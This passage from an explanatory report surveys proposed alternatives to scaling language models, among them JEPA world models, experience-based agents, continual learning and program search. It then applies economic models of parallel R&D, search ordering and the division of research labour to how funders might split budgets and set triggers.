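OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to expect a change near the top of this table. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes a talk in which Altman bet that there is another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling has failed. But the switch from LSTMs to transformers kept gradient descent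 and next-word prediction, so another switch of that size could leave most of today's data, chips and training methods in use.

Some proposals don't change the network. In *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for teams of specialized agents instead of one ever-larger model. They derive that a team needs exponentially fewer examples than a single learner, assuming that tasks divide cleanly and that the system almost always sends each task to the right specialist. The single learner in their comparison makes no assumptions about the structure of its data, which is a poor description of a language model. Since each specialist can be an ordinary language model, the proposal is closer to a refinement of current methods than to an alternative.

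### Predicting abstract states

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, targets the weak grasp of the physical world that he sees in language models. Its best-known version is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns from video in three steps:

1. Software hides patches of a video clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into an embedding, a set of numbers that summarizes it.
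2. Another network, the predictor, estimates the embedding of the hidden patches.
3. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to make the estimate more accurate.

The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = | P(E(x), m) − Ē(y) |

In this loss, x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m marks the positions of the hidden patches, E is the encoder, and P is the predictor. Because the loss compares embeddings rather than pixels, the system can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field.

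This creates a problem called collapse, which pixel prediction doesn't have. The encoder could produce the same embedding for every video, making the predictions perfect but uninformative about the video. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking the target from Ē, a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes another common remedy, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes collapsed embeddings.

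#### From video to robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm to train a new predictor, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and a proposed movement.

A person gives the system a photograph of the desired result. The software samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts an embedding of each outcome, and keeps the movements whose embeddings are closest to the photograph's. It repeats this ten times, sampling near the best candidates each time. The robot then makes one movement, looks again and replans.

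In two labs that were not in the training data, a robot using V-JEPA 2 to plan its movements picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task.

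These results come from only ten trials per task in each lab. For pick-and-place, the researchers gave the robot photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

#### RoboJEPA

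Meta's successor reduces the need for intermediate photographs. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. They gave each robot only a photograph of the final result. They also tested two vision-language-action models, which build on language models and follow written instructions.

| Task | RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
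|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift it | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The comparison is rough because the systems received different kinds of instructions and training. The researchers suspect the text-following models did badly at lifting because the verb "lift" is rare in their robot data. On the hardest task, though, the better of those models succeeded about twice as often as RoboJEPA.

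RoboJEPA also has a scaling law, much like a language model's. Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error fits this curve:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is computing power, E is the floor, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the error of the larger ones. Abilities appeared in order as computing power increased. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but could push an object toward a target only after about 10²².

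The largest run used about 10²³ operations, around 200 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but the models are already close to the floor on both of the study's tests. The training data contain only 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, a little over three working years for one person. The researchers expect further progress to need more varied data, not just more parameters. Training the models to predict more steps ahead also lowered the floor.

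#### Companies building world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product within months.

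Some evidence suggests that JEPA is efficient with language as well as robots. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* describes VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that LeCun and colleagues published in December 2025. It roughly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports a bolder claim, made by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in October, that a small model with good data can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. A better internal picture would support LeCun's view of what models should learn, but nobody has yet used one to build a system that does more useful work than a leading language model.

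"World model" is also a much broader label than JEPA. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a world model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. It is a transformer that predicts what comes next, and its performance improves with computing power. If Atlas succeeds, it would support the idea that AI needs to learn from more than text, but count against LeCun's claim that generating every detail is the wrong way to do it.

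### Learning from experience

The AI researcher David Silver shares Sutton's objection that language models imitate people instead of learning from their own actions. In a 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience," the two predicted that agents learning mainly from experience would gain superhuman abilities.

The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them, so the agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of a method for this, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. Its basic rule is:

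V(s) ← V(s) + η × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated future reward from situation s, r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ is the situation it reaches next. γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and η sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a chess program estimates a 60% chance of winning, then makes a move and estimates 70%. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back to the estimates for early positions.

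#### AlphaZero and Ineffable Intelligence

The most famous success of learning from experience is AlphaZero, which Silver helped create at DeepMind. It started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search for good moves. After 44 million games of chess, it was stronger than the best conventional chess program. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a computer find a learning rule from the experience of many agents. On a standard set of Atari games, that rule beat the ones people had designed.

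Silver has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Oh is among its co-founders. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established product. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, the venture capital firm Sequoia led the round. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, says the company plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

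The main weakness of this plan is that games are unusually easy to learn from. A computer can simulate chess perfectly, play millions of games in a few hours and determine with certainty who won. Businesses, hospitals and laboratories offer none of these advantages. An agent that starts without human knowledge also has to rediscover an enormous amount that a language model learns from text.

#### Oak Lab

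Sutton's view makes AlphaZero's method look harder to extend. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* explains their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge will always be approximate, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and considers synthetic data a big mistake.

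In July 2026, Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab, which plans to build agents that learn during use. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas." Sutton and Javed eventually want a trillion-parameter agent that can keep learning and planning as events happen while using 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Oak Lab is therefore proposing a much larger departure from current methods than Ineffable, though both want agents to learn from experience.

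### Updating knowledge after deployment

Developers can try to address the limits of frozen weights without giving up language models. The simplest way is to save notes and feed them back to the model later, which companies already do. More ambitious designs change some or all of the weights while the system is in use.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described in *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* (2024), adds a small network that serves as a memory. As the model reads, the memory tries to recall the information associated with each new piece of text. A large error means that the text was surprising, and the memory changes more. Leaving out a term that carries surprise forward from earlier text, the update is:

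M_new = (1 − f) × M_old − η × (gradient of the error)

M stands for the memory's weights, f is the share of old memory that fades, and η sets the size of the change. The largest version had only 760 million parameters, but it handled more than two million tokens of text and beat much larger models, including GPT-4, on a test of finding and combining facts in very long documents. This result shows an improved memory for long documents, but not that a model can get better at a job over several months.

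Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues went further in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) by letting a model change its main weights. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for notes that later help it answer questions without the passage. Its accuracy rose to 47%, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

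The main weakness of changing a model's weights after deployment is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Networks can also lose the ability to learn at all. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few of the least useful units. Sutton now says that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable." The experiments support the narrower claim that the method preserves a network's ability to learn new tasks, which is different from remembering old ones.

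Changing weights is expensive too. Today a company can serve thousands of customers at once from one set of weights. If every customer's copy learned different things, the company would have to store and run many versions and check each one for damage.

Large labs and companies founded by their former employees are working on continual learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation and considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. Tworek also said that a company as commercial as OpenAI can no longer do this kind of fundamental research.

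### Searching for programs

Chollet and Marcus think neural networks are unreliable at applying exact rules to unfamiliar cases. A short computer program doesn't have this problem, because a program that sorts ten names correctly can also sort ten million. Program synthesis systems search for such programs automatically. Given a few examples of inputs and outputs, the system tries candidate programs until one reproduces every example, then runs it on a new input.

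Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many candidates. With 50 basic operations, there are 50¹⁰ possible ten-step programs, or about 100 quadrillion. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest which programs to try first, and in 2025 he and Mike Knoop, his co-founder at ARC Prize, started a company called Ndea to pursue this. Marcus favors a broader category, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

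Such combinations have worked well. In 2024, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept those that fit the examples. This method solved 50% of a public set. That year, Google DeepMind also published AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that makes strict logical deductions. When the deductions run out, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

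Both examples used a language model to make the search manageable, so they don't show that AI has to move beyond deep learning. They also had clear examples or rules to test each suggestion against, but much human expertise is hard to write down in that form. Transformer describes a 1970s program that diagnosed infections using rules supplied by doctors, which left out everything the doctors couldn't put into words. Neural guidance helps find a program, but someone still has to decide what the program's basic operations are and how to recognize a correct answer. Language models have meanwhile become very good at the puzzles Chollet designed to expose their weaknesses, so the original motivation for this alternative has weakened more than that of any other.

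### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

None of these alternatives comes close to today's best language models across a wide range of work. One explanation is that they are worse ideas, and have lost as Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computing power. In 1997, for example, a chess computer using massive search defeated the world champion, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game.

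This counts most against approaches that depend on hand-chosen rules or symbols. It counts less against JEPA, which learns its own abstractions, and hardly at all against learning from experience, which is Sutton's own program. It could even count against language models, which depend on a limited supply of human knowledge.

Sara Hooker offered a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the basic algorithms by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only once they ran on graphics chips built for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

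Today's AI chips are fastest when they perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers, which suits transformers very well. The chips are poorly suited to searching through programs, because each program does something different, and to agents that learn from each moment as it happens, because such agents can't group thousands of examples together. Hooker's explanation is therefore plausible for program synthesis and for Oak Lab.

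It doesn't explain much about JEPA, because V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are themselves transformers and run on ordinary graphics chips. Shortages of robot data and money better explain their limits. AMI Labs and Ineffable together raised about 0.3% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026.

Both explanations predict that alternatives will be behind today, so their being behind is weak evidence for either. A more informative test would give an alternative and a transformer the same data and number of operations, and compare how fast they improve on the same tasks. If the alternative improved faster but took much longer to run, that would support Hooker's explanation. If it still improved more slowly after serious effort to tune it, the problem would more likely be the idea itself.

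### How independent the bets are

Having several alternatives is less reassuring if they are likely to fail together. Suppose four approaches each have a 20% chance of supplying what AGI needs. If their chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a common obstacle defeats all four, and each has an independent 40% chance otherwise. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 44%.

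The approaches do have a lot in common:

| Approach | Chips | Gradient descent | Source of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Graphics chips | Yes | Internet video and robot recordings |
| Ineffable's agents | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Yes, in Silver's earlier systems | The agents' own experience |
| Titans and self-adapting models | The same as language models | Yes | Human text, plus what they meet in use |
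| Guided program search | Ordinary processors, plus graphics chips for the neural network | For the neural network | A few examples, plus the neural network's training data |

Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Ineffable chose Nvidia chips, so a shortage of them would slow Ineffable as well as the leading labs. If Sutton is right that deep learning needs to be thoroughly reworked, all of these approaches except the purest kind of program search have the same flaw as language models. The approaches are most independent in where their knowledge comes from. For example, running out of human text would hardly affect an agent that learns by acting.

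The approaches are also becoming less distinct. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes one robot system that adds JEPA-style prediction to a pretrained vision-language model, and another whose predictor starts from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's language model. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) combines JEPA with neurosymbolic methods. Meta kept developing JEPA after LeCun left, and Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs. Current methods already make considerable use of reinforcement learning, which is a form of learning from experience.

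If large labs keep adopting the alternatives, the missing idea might be introduced as a new feature of a language model, and people could argue for years about whether current methods had been enough.

All four alternatives need some way to tell success from failure. RoboJEPA needs a photograph of the result, Silver's agents need a reward, self-adapting models need questions with known answers, and program search needs examples to match. LeCun and his colleagues hope to extend planning to abstract goals such as entering a new market, but a photograph can't specify a good business decision in advance. If the main obstacle to AGI is work whose quality is hard to judge, none of the four approaches has yet shown a way around it.

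## Dividing research between scaling and alternatives

None of the alternatives is ready to replace current methods, but anyone with a research budget has to decide how much to spend on them. The right amount depends on how likely scaling is to be enough to reach AGI, how quickly each kind of research runs into diminishing returns, and what others already fund.

### A simple model

Let p be the chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI, and let x be the share of a budget that goes to scaling. Suppose that money spent on scaling pays off only if scaling is enough, and that money spent on alternatives pays off only if it isn't. If f gives the payoff from a share of the budget, the expected payoff is:

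p × f(x) + (1 − p) × f(1 − x)

If payoffs grow with the logarithm of spending, the best x is simply p. If they grow with the square root of spending, the best share is:

x = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If every dollar achieves as much as the one before, the whole budget should go to the likelier bet.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Best share for scaling, logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Constant returns |
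|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Any split |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Diminishing returns are the only reason to hedge in this model. With constant returns, the last dollar spent on scaling does as much good as the first, so it never makes sense to switch to an approach that is less likely to succeed. With logarithmic returns, going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. Once scaling has received most of the money, the next dollar can do more good in a small program on alternatives, even though that program will probably fail.

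Logarithmic returns are a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefits of research should often grow roughly this way. If a problem might take $1 million, $100 million or $10 billion to solve, each doubling of spending has about the same chance of being the one that solves it. For problems that earlier research has failed to solve, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives a long-tailed Pareto distribution of difficulty. In its simplest form, this is Lindy's rule applied to research effort instead of years. Doubling all the research done so far gives a 50% chance of success, and doubling it again adds only 25 percentage points.

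People who know more about a problem can improve on this guess. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could have paid for vaccines for billions of people. Some AI research has a similar threshold, since half the money needed for a large training run doesn't buy half its results.

The assumption about returns also determines how much a bad split wastes. Suppose scaling has an 80% chance of being enough, and a funder gives it 97% of the budget. With logarithmic returns, this is as wasteful as losing 20% of the budget and splitting the rest optimally. With square-root returns, the equivalent loss is 0.5%.

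The model overstates the value of alternatives by assuming that they can succeed whenever scaling fails. If research on them has only a 50% chance of being useful in that case, the 20% weight on alternatives falls to 10%, and the best share for scaling under logarithmic returns rises from 80% to 89%. But the model also leaves out the fact that research on alternatives can be useful even if scaling is enough, since large labs have already borrowed ideas from alternative designs.

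### What other people already fund

The ideal split between scaling and alternatives applies to the whole field, and a single funder controls only part of it. Suppose the field spends 100 units, 97 of them on scaling, and the ideal share for scaling is 80%. With logarithmic returns, one more unit is worth about eight times as much in alternatives (0.2/3) as in scaling (0.8/97). A small funder should therefore put all its money into alternatives. It doesn't need a balanced portfolio of its own, because the field would reach the ideal split only after alternatives received about 21 more units.

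That advice depends on scaling's ideal share being below 97%. A 97:3 split is correct only if the chance that scaling is enough is 97% with logarithmic returns, or 85% with square-root returns. With square-root returns, a small funder who thinks the chance is 90% should therefore support scaling.

Nobody knows how the field divides its research between scaling and alternatives. Transformer reports that World Labs raised $1 billion, Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million, and Unreasonable Labs, which works on neurosymbolic AI, raised $13.5 million. With AMI Labs and Ineffable, the total is about $3.5 billion, or roughly 0.5% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The comparison understates the effort on alternatives, because much of the four large companies' spending pays for serving customers. Large labs also study new designs. OpenAI, for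 example, recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to work on new architectures.

Alternatives to scaling can become crowded too. In a model by the economist Pankaj Tandon, some duplication of research is useful when success is uncertain, but competing firms may duplicate far too much. In March 2026, AMI Labs' chief executive, LeBrun, predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that within six months every company would use the label to raise money. A funder who wants to support neglected research should therefore check how much money each alternative already attracts and consider less fashionable ones.

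### Frontier labs, public funders and universities

A frontier lab cares about its own position as well as the field's progress. It can often use ideas that other people publish, which weakens its incentive to fund the research behind them. Google researchers invented the transformer, for example, but OpenAI built the first hit product with it. A lab also already has the chips and engineers that scaling requires, so more scaling costs it less than it would cost a newcomer.

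A critic quoted in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* claims that AI companies have invested too much to admit a mistake and can only "double down." Money already spent is not a good reason to keep scaling, but investors who expect to be repaid may make it hard to stop.

Some labs report a substantial hedge. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that about half of the lab's effort goes to scaling and half to innovation. He has also put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, according to Transformer. The two figures match the logarithmic rule exactly, though probably by coincidence. "Innovation" presumably includes many improvements to current methods, which count as scaling here.

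A public funder should count benefits to everyone, including companies that copy the results. Since private investors already pay for scaling, public money can usually do more elsewhere. The think tank AEI describes a RAND paper that recommends the US pursue a portfolio of alternatives to "hyperscaling" in its competition with China. RAND's *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* names better ways to generate synthetic data and architectures that need less data as the two main drivers of near-term progress. If so, some alternatives would be worth funding even if scaling turned out to be enough.

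A university group can't afford a frontier training run, and adding its budget to a company's would make no noticeable difference, but it can afford to test unpopular ideas at small scale. The history of American fighter jets offers some encouragement. Lorell's *The Cutting Edge* found that experience mattered, but that the most dramatic breakthroughs came from secondary or marginal companies trying to catch up with the leaders. These companies could build whole aircraft, though, so the finding supports well-funded start-ups more than university groups.

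### Running projects in parallel

A funder doesn't have to choose between alternatives at the start. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a RAND study for the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson concluded that it can be efficient to run several projects side by side while they are still cheap. The case is clearest when the goal is a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system.

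*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) examines and extends a numerical example from Nelson (1961), in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. If no prototype is good, the Air Force finishes a poor one.

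| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Two prototypes cost less on average than one because the second reduces the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%. That saves $12 million on average, while the second prototype costs $10 million. The last row is Scherer's addition. Trying designs one at a time is the cheapest strategy but the slowest, so it is the best choice only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. Scherer notes that small university projects typically work this way. A public funder can make up for the slow pace by supporting several groups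 with different approaches at the same time.

AI research meets Nelson's three conditions well. Suppose a pilot of a new architecture costs $50 million, a full-scale training run costs $5 billion, and one design in ten is good enough to justify the full run. Ten pilots would cost $500 million and have a 65% chance of finding at least one good design. Testing all ten at full scale would cost $50 billion.

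Using pilots to decide what to fund works only if they predict what happens at full scale. RoboJEPA is encouraging because its smaller versions accurately predicted the error of the larger ones. But a design that works only above a certain size would fail its pilot and lose its funding.

The atomic bomb project shows how hard it is to tell which approaches will fail. In May 1942, American officials were supporting five ways to produce the bomb's nuclear material and expected each to cost about $100 million. Opinions about which was best changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favorites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials canceled its production plant in November 1942. The other four methods went into production. According to Scherer, poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge. Canceling the plant may have been right for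 a wartime project, but the centrifuge was still worth a small research program.

Scherer also found that it is cheapest to start with fairly few projects and add more if they fail. In one example, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. Under the best plan, the funder starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. The exact schedule matters less than the total number of projects. The case for waiting between projects is stronger if lessons from early ones can improve later ones, but projects that can help one another while still running strengthen the case for running them together.

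### Which uncertain option to try first

Sometimes a team has only enough people or chips for one project at a time. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out which one to try first. Each option has an uncertain payoff X, and finding out what it is costs c. Ignoring delays, the option's index z is the number that satisfies:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right side is the average amount by which the payoff beats z, counting shortfalls as zero. A team that already had a payoff of z would therefore gain nothing on average by paying to investigate the option. The best strategy is to try the option with the highest index, then the next highest, and stop once the best payoff so far is higher than every remaining index.

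This rule can favor an option that looks worse. In Weitzman's example, an organization is considering two technologies that might make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper and has a much higher average payoff, but its index is only 70 (from 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z)), while omega's is 140 (from 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z)). The organization should therefore try omega first, because it can still develop alpha if omega fails and won't need to pay for alpha if omega works.

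Delay reduces this advantage. In Weitzman's full example, the interest rate is 10% per period, and omega takes two periods to develop while alpha takes one. The indices become 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha, so omega still ranks first, but only narrowly.

The same calculation can compare scaling with an alternative. Suppose AGI is worth $500 billion to a developer. Another round of scaling costs $100 billion and has a 60% chance of producing AGI, while an alternative costs $2 billion and has a 5% chance. An option that costs c and has probability p of paying R, and otherwise pays nothing, has an index of R − c/p. The index is about $333 billion for scaling and $460 billion for the alternative, because a dollar spent on the alternative buys about four times as much probability of success.

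Now suppose scaling takes two years, the alternative takes five, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The index falls to $221 billion for scaling and $33 billion for the alternative, so scaling should come first.

The order reverses because the model allows only one project at a time, so a slow project delays everything else. A large developer can avoid this by starting the cheap long shot now and continuing to scale while it runs. Weitzman lists the lack of parallel search among the model's limitations. The model also doesn't let a team abandon a project halfway, collect income before the search ends, or learn about one option from another. All of these limitations matter in AI. For example, scaled-up models earn money long before they reach AGI, and an obstacle that blocks one alternative may block the others.

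### How researchers divide themselves

No one directs the whole field, so the split also depends on what individual researchers choose. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that one of two methods is more promising, so they all use it. Each choice seems reasonable, but the community would have a better chance of finding the structure if some chemists used the other method.

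Suppose there are 100 researchers. With enough people, the better method has a 60% chance of success and the other a 20% chance. Following Kitcher, assume that at most one of the methods can work. If n people use a method whose full chance of success is p, their actual chance is:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

With k = 0.1, the first few dozen people bring a method close to its maximum chance of success. If all 100 use the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. The best split puts about 56 people on the better method and 44 on the other, which raises the chance to 80%.

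Kitcher argues that ambition can bring researchers close to this split. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As more people use the better method, each person's chance of winning with it falls, so some switch. In this example, they settle at about 77 to 23, which gives the community a 78% chance of success.

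Ambition doesn't help when a method produces little until enough people join, a case Kitcher also considers. Suppose each method now needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success, and all 100 researchers use the better one, so each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone has only about a 0.15% chance. But if five people switch together, each has about a 0.63% chance, slightly better than before. Kitcher concludes that a lab director who can move a whole team may help a community escape a bad split.

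David Silver's departure from Google DeepMind fits this description because other DeepMind veterans also joined Ineffable, so none of them had to pursue the idea alone. A public funder could similarly pay for a few complete teams instead of spreading the same money over many individual grants.

The model's exact numbers are not very trustworthy. Weisberg and Muldoon argue in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that slightly weakening two of the model's key assumptions changes its behavior qualitatively. Kitcher also acknowledges that researchers need a rough idea of each method's prospects and how many people are using it. This information is hard to get in AI because companies keep much of their research secret.

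### Whether labs can wait

A lab might prefer to spend nothing on alternatives until scaling stalls. According to Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, companies would then need only a few months to try the proposals they already had. Researchers would also know more by then about what current methods lack, and experiments would be cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search by AI agents that costs $10 million today would cost about $160,000 in three years.

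The plan to wait assumes that someone else keeps producing proposals. If every lab waited, there would be few new ones to try. An untested proposal may also be far from a working system. For example, LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and four years later the best-known systems based on it were still being trained to pick up objects.

Researchers can't always switch methods quickly either. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and stresses the need for well-planned training and recruitment. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that national research programs take years to mature and that starting and stopping them whenever forecasts change is expensive, so they recommend steady funding whatever one believes about timelines. In another interview on Versolexis, Hassabis predicted that labs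 able to invent new algorithmic ideas would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, though as the head of such a lab he has an interest in saying so.

A rough calculation shows when an early start is worth the money. Starting now is better than waiting if:

q × s × d × V > C

Here q is the chance that scaling falls short, s is the chance that the early program produces something useful, d is the number of years it would then save, V is the value of each year saved, and C is the extra cost of starting now. Suppose a program costs $500 million a year for four years, has a 10% chance of being useful, and would save three years. If scaling has a 40% chance of falling short, the program is worth funding when each year saved is worth more than about $17 billion. If scaling has only a 5% chance of falling short, that threshold rises to about $133 billion.

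Both figures are well below the $720 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026, so a large developer that expects to profit from AGI has good reason to start early. But the result depends on s, which nobody can estimate well. If s were 1% instead of 10%, the thresholds would be ten times as high. For anyone who would rather AGI came later, V could be negative.

Work on the alternatives doesn't all have to start at the same time. A new network design that runs on existing chips can wait longer, because a lab could test it within weeks. An approach that needs new hardware, years of robot recordings or a generation of specially trained researchers has to start before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. Even a small program can help in the meantime. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* notes that a second approach can provide information and keep an option open, as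 well as protect against the failure of the first.

### Setting triggers

A funder who starts with a small program needs to know when to expand it. A trigger is an observable result, chosen in advance, that prompts a change in how research effort is divided. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away, but a funder couldn't use them to detect a stall in scaling.

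Their report also recommends watching whether AI's abilities keep improving with computing power as investment grows. That could reveal a stall, but they don't say how small an improvement should cause concern.

Even the two concrete triggers are open to interpretation. AI translated the 500,000-line software project in under two weeks, but people would probably have needed much longer. Whether this meets the first trigger depends on whether "multiweek" refers to the AI's time or a person's, how much help the AI received, and whether the AI has to succeed once or most of the time. A useful trigger specifies these details in advance, along with who will measure the result and by what date.

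A funder could write triggers like these:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| METR's longest 50% time horizon less than doubles in a year, although training compute kept growing | Move a tenth of the scaling budget to alternatives |
| A training run with ten times more compute misses the error predicted from smaller runs, and engineers find no mistake | Re-estimate p and the split within a month |
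| An alternative improves faster than a transformer across a hundredfold increase in compute, using the same data | Pay for a full-scale run |
| Models complete 160-hour projects half of the time | Review every project that needs more than five years |

The first threshold leaves plenty of room for noise. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, and even at the older pace they would more than triple. The funder should also decide what to do if METR runs out of tasks hard enough to measure progress, because a missing measurement would not mean that progress had stalled.

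Sarma and colleagues warn against using indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without causing a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose thresholds in advance, disagree about what they mean once AI reaches them, and can't foresee the circumstances. But an indicator that requires no response is easy to ignore. One compromise is to set a default response that a named person can override only by explaining why in writing.

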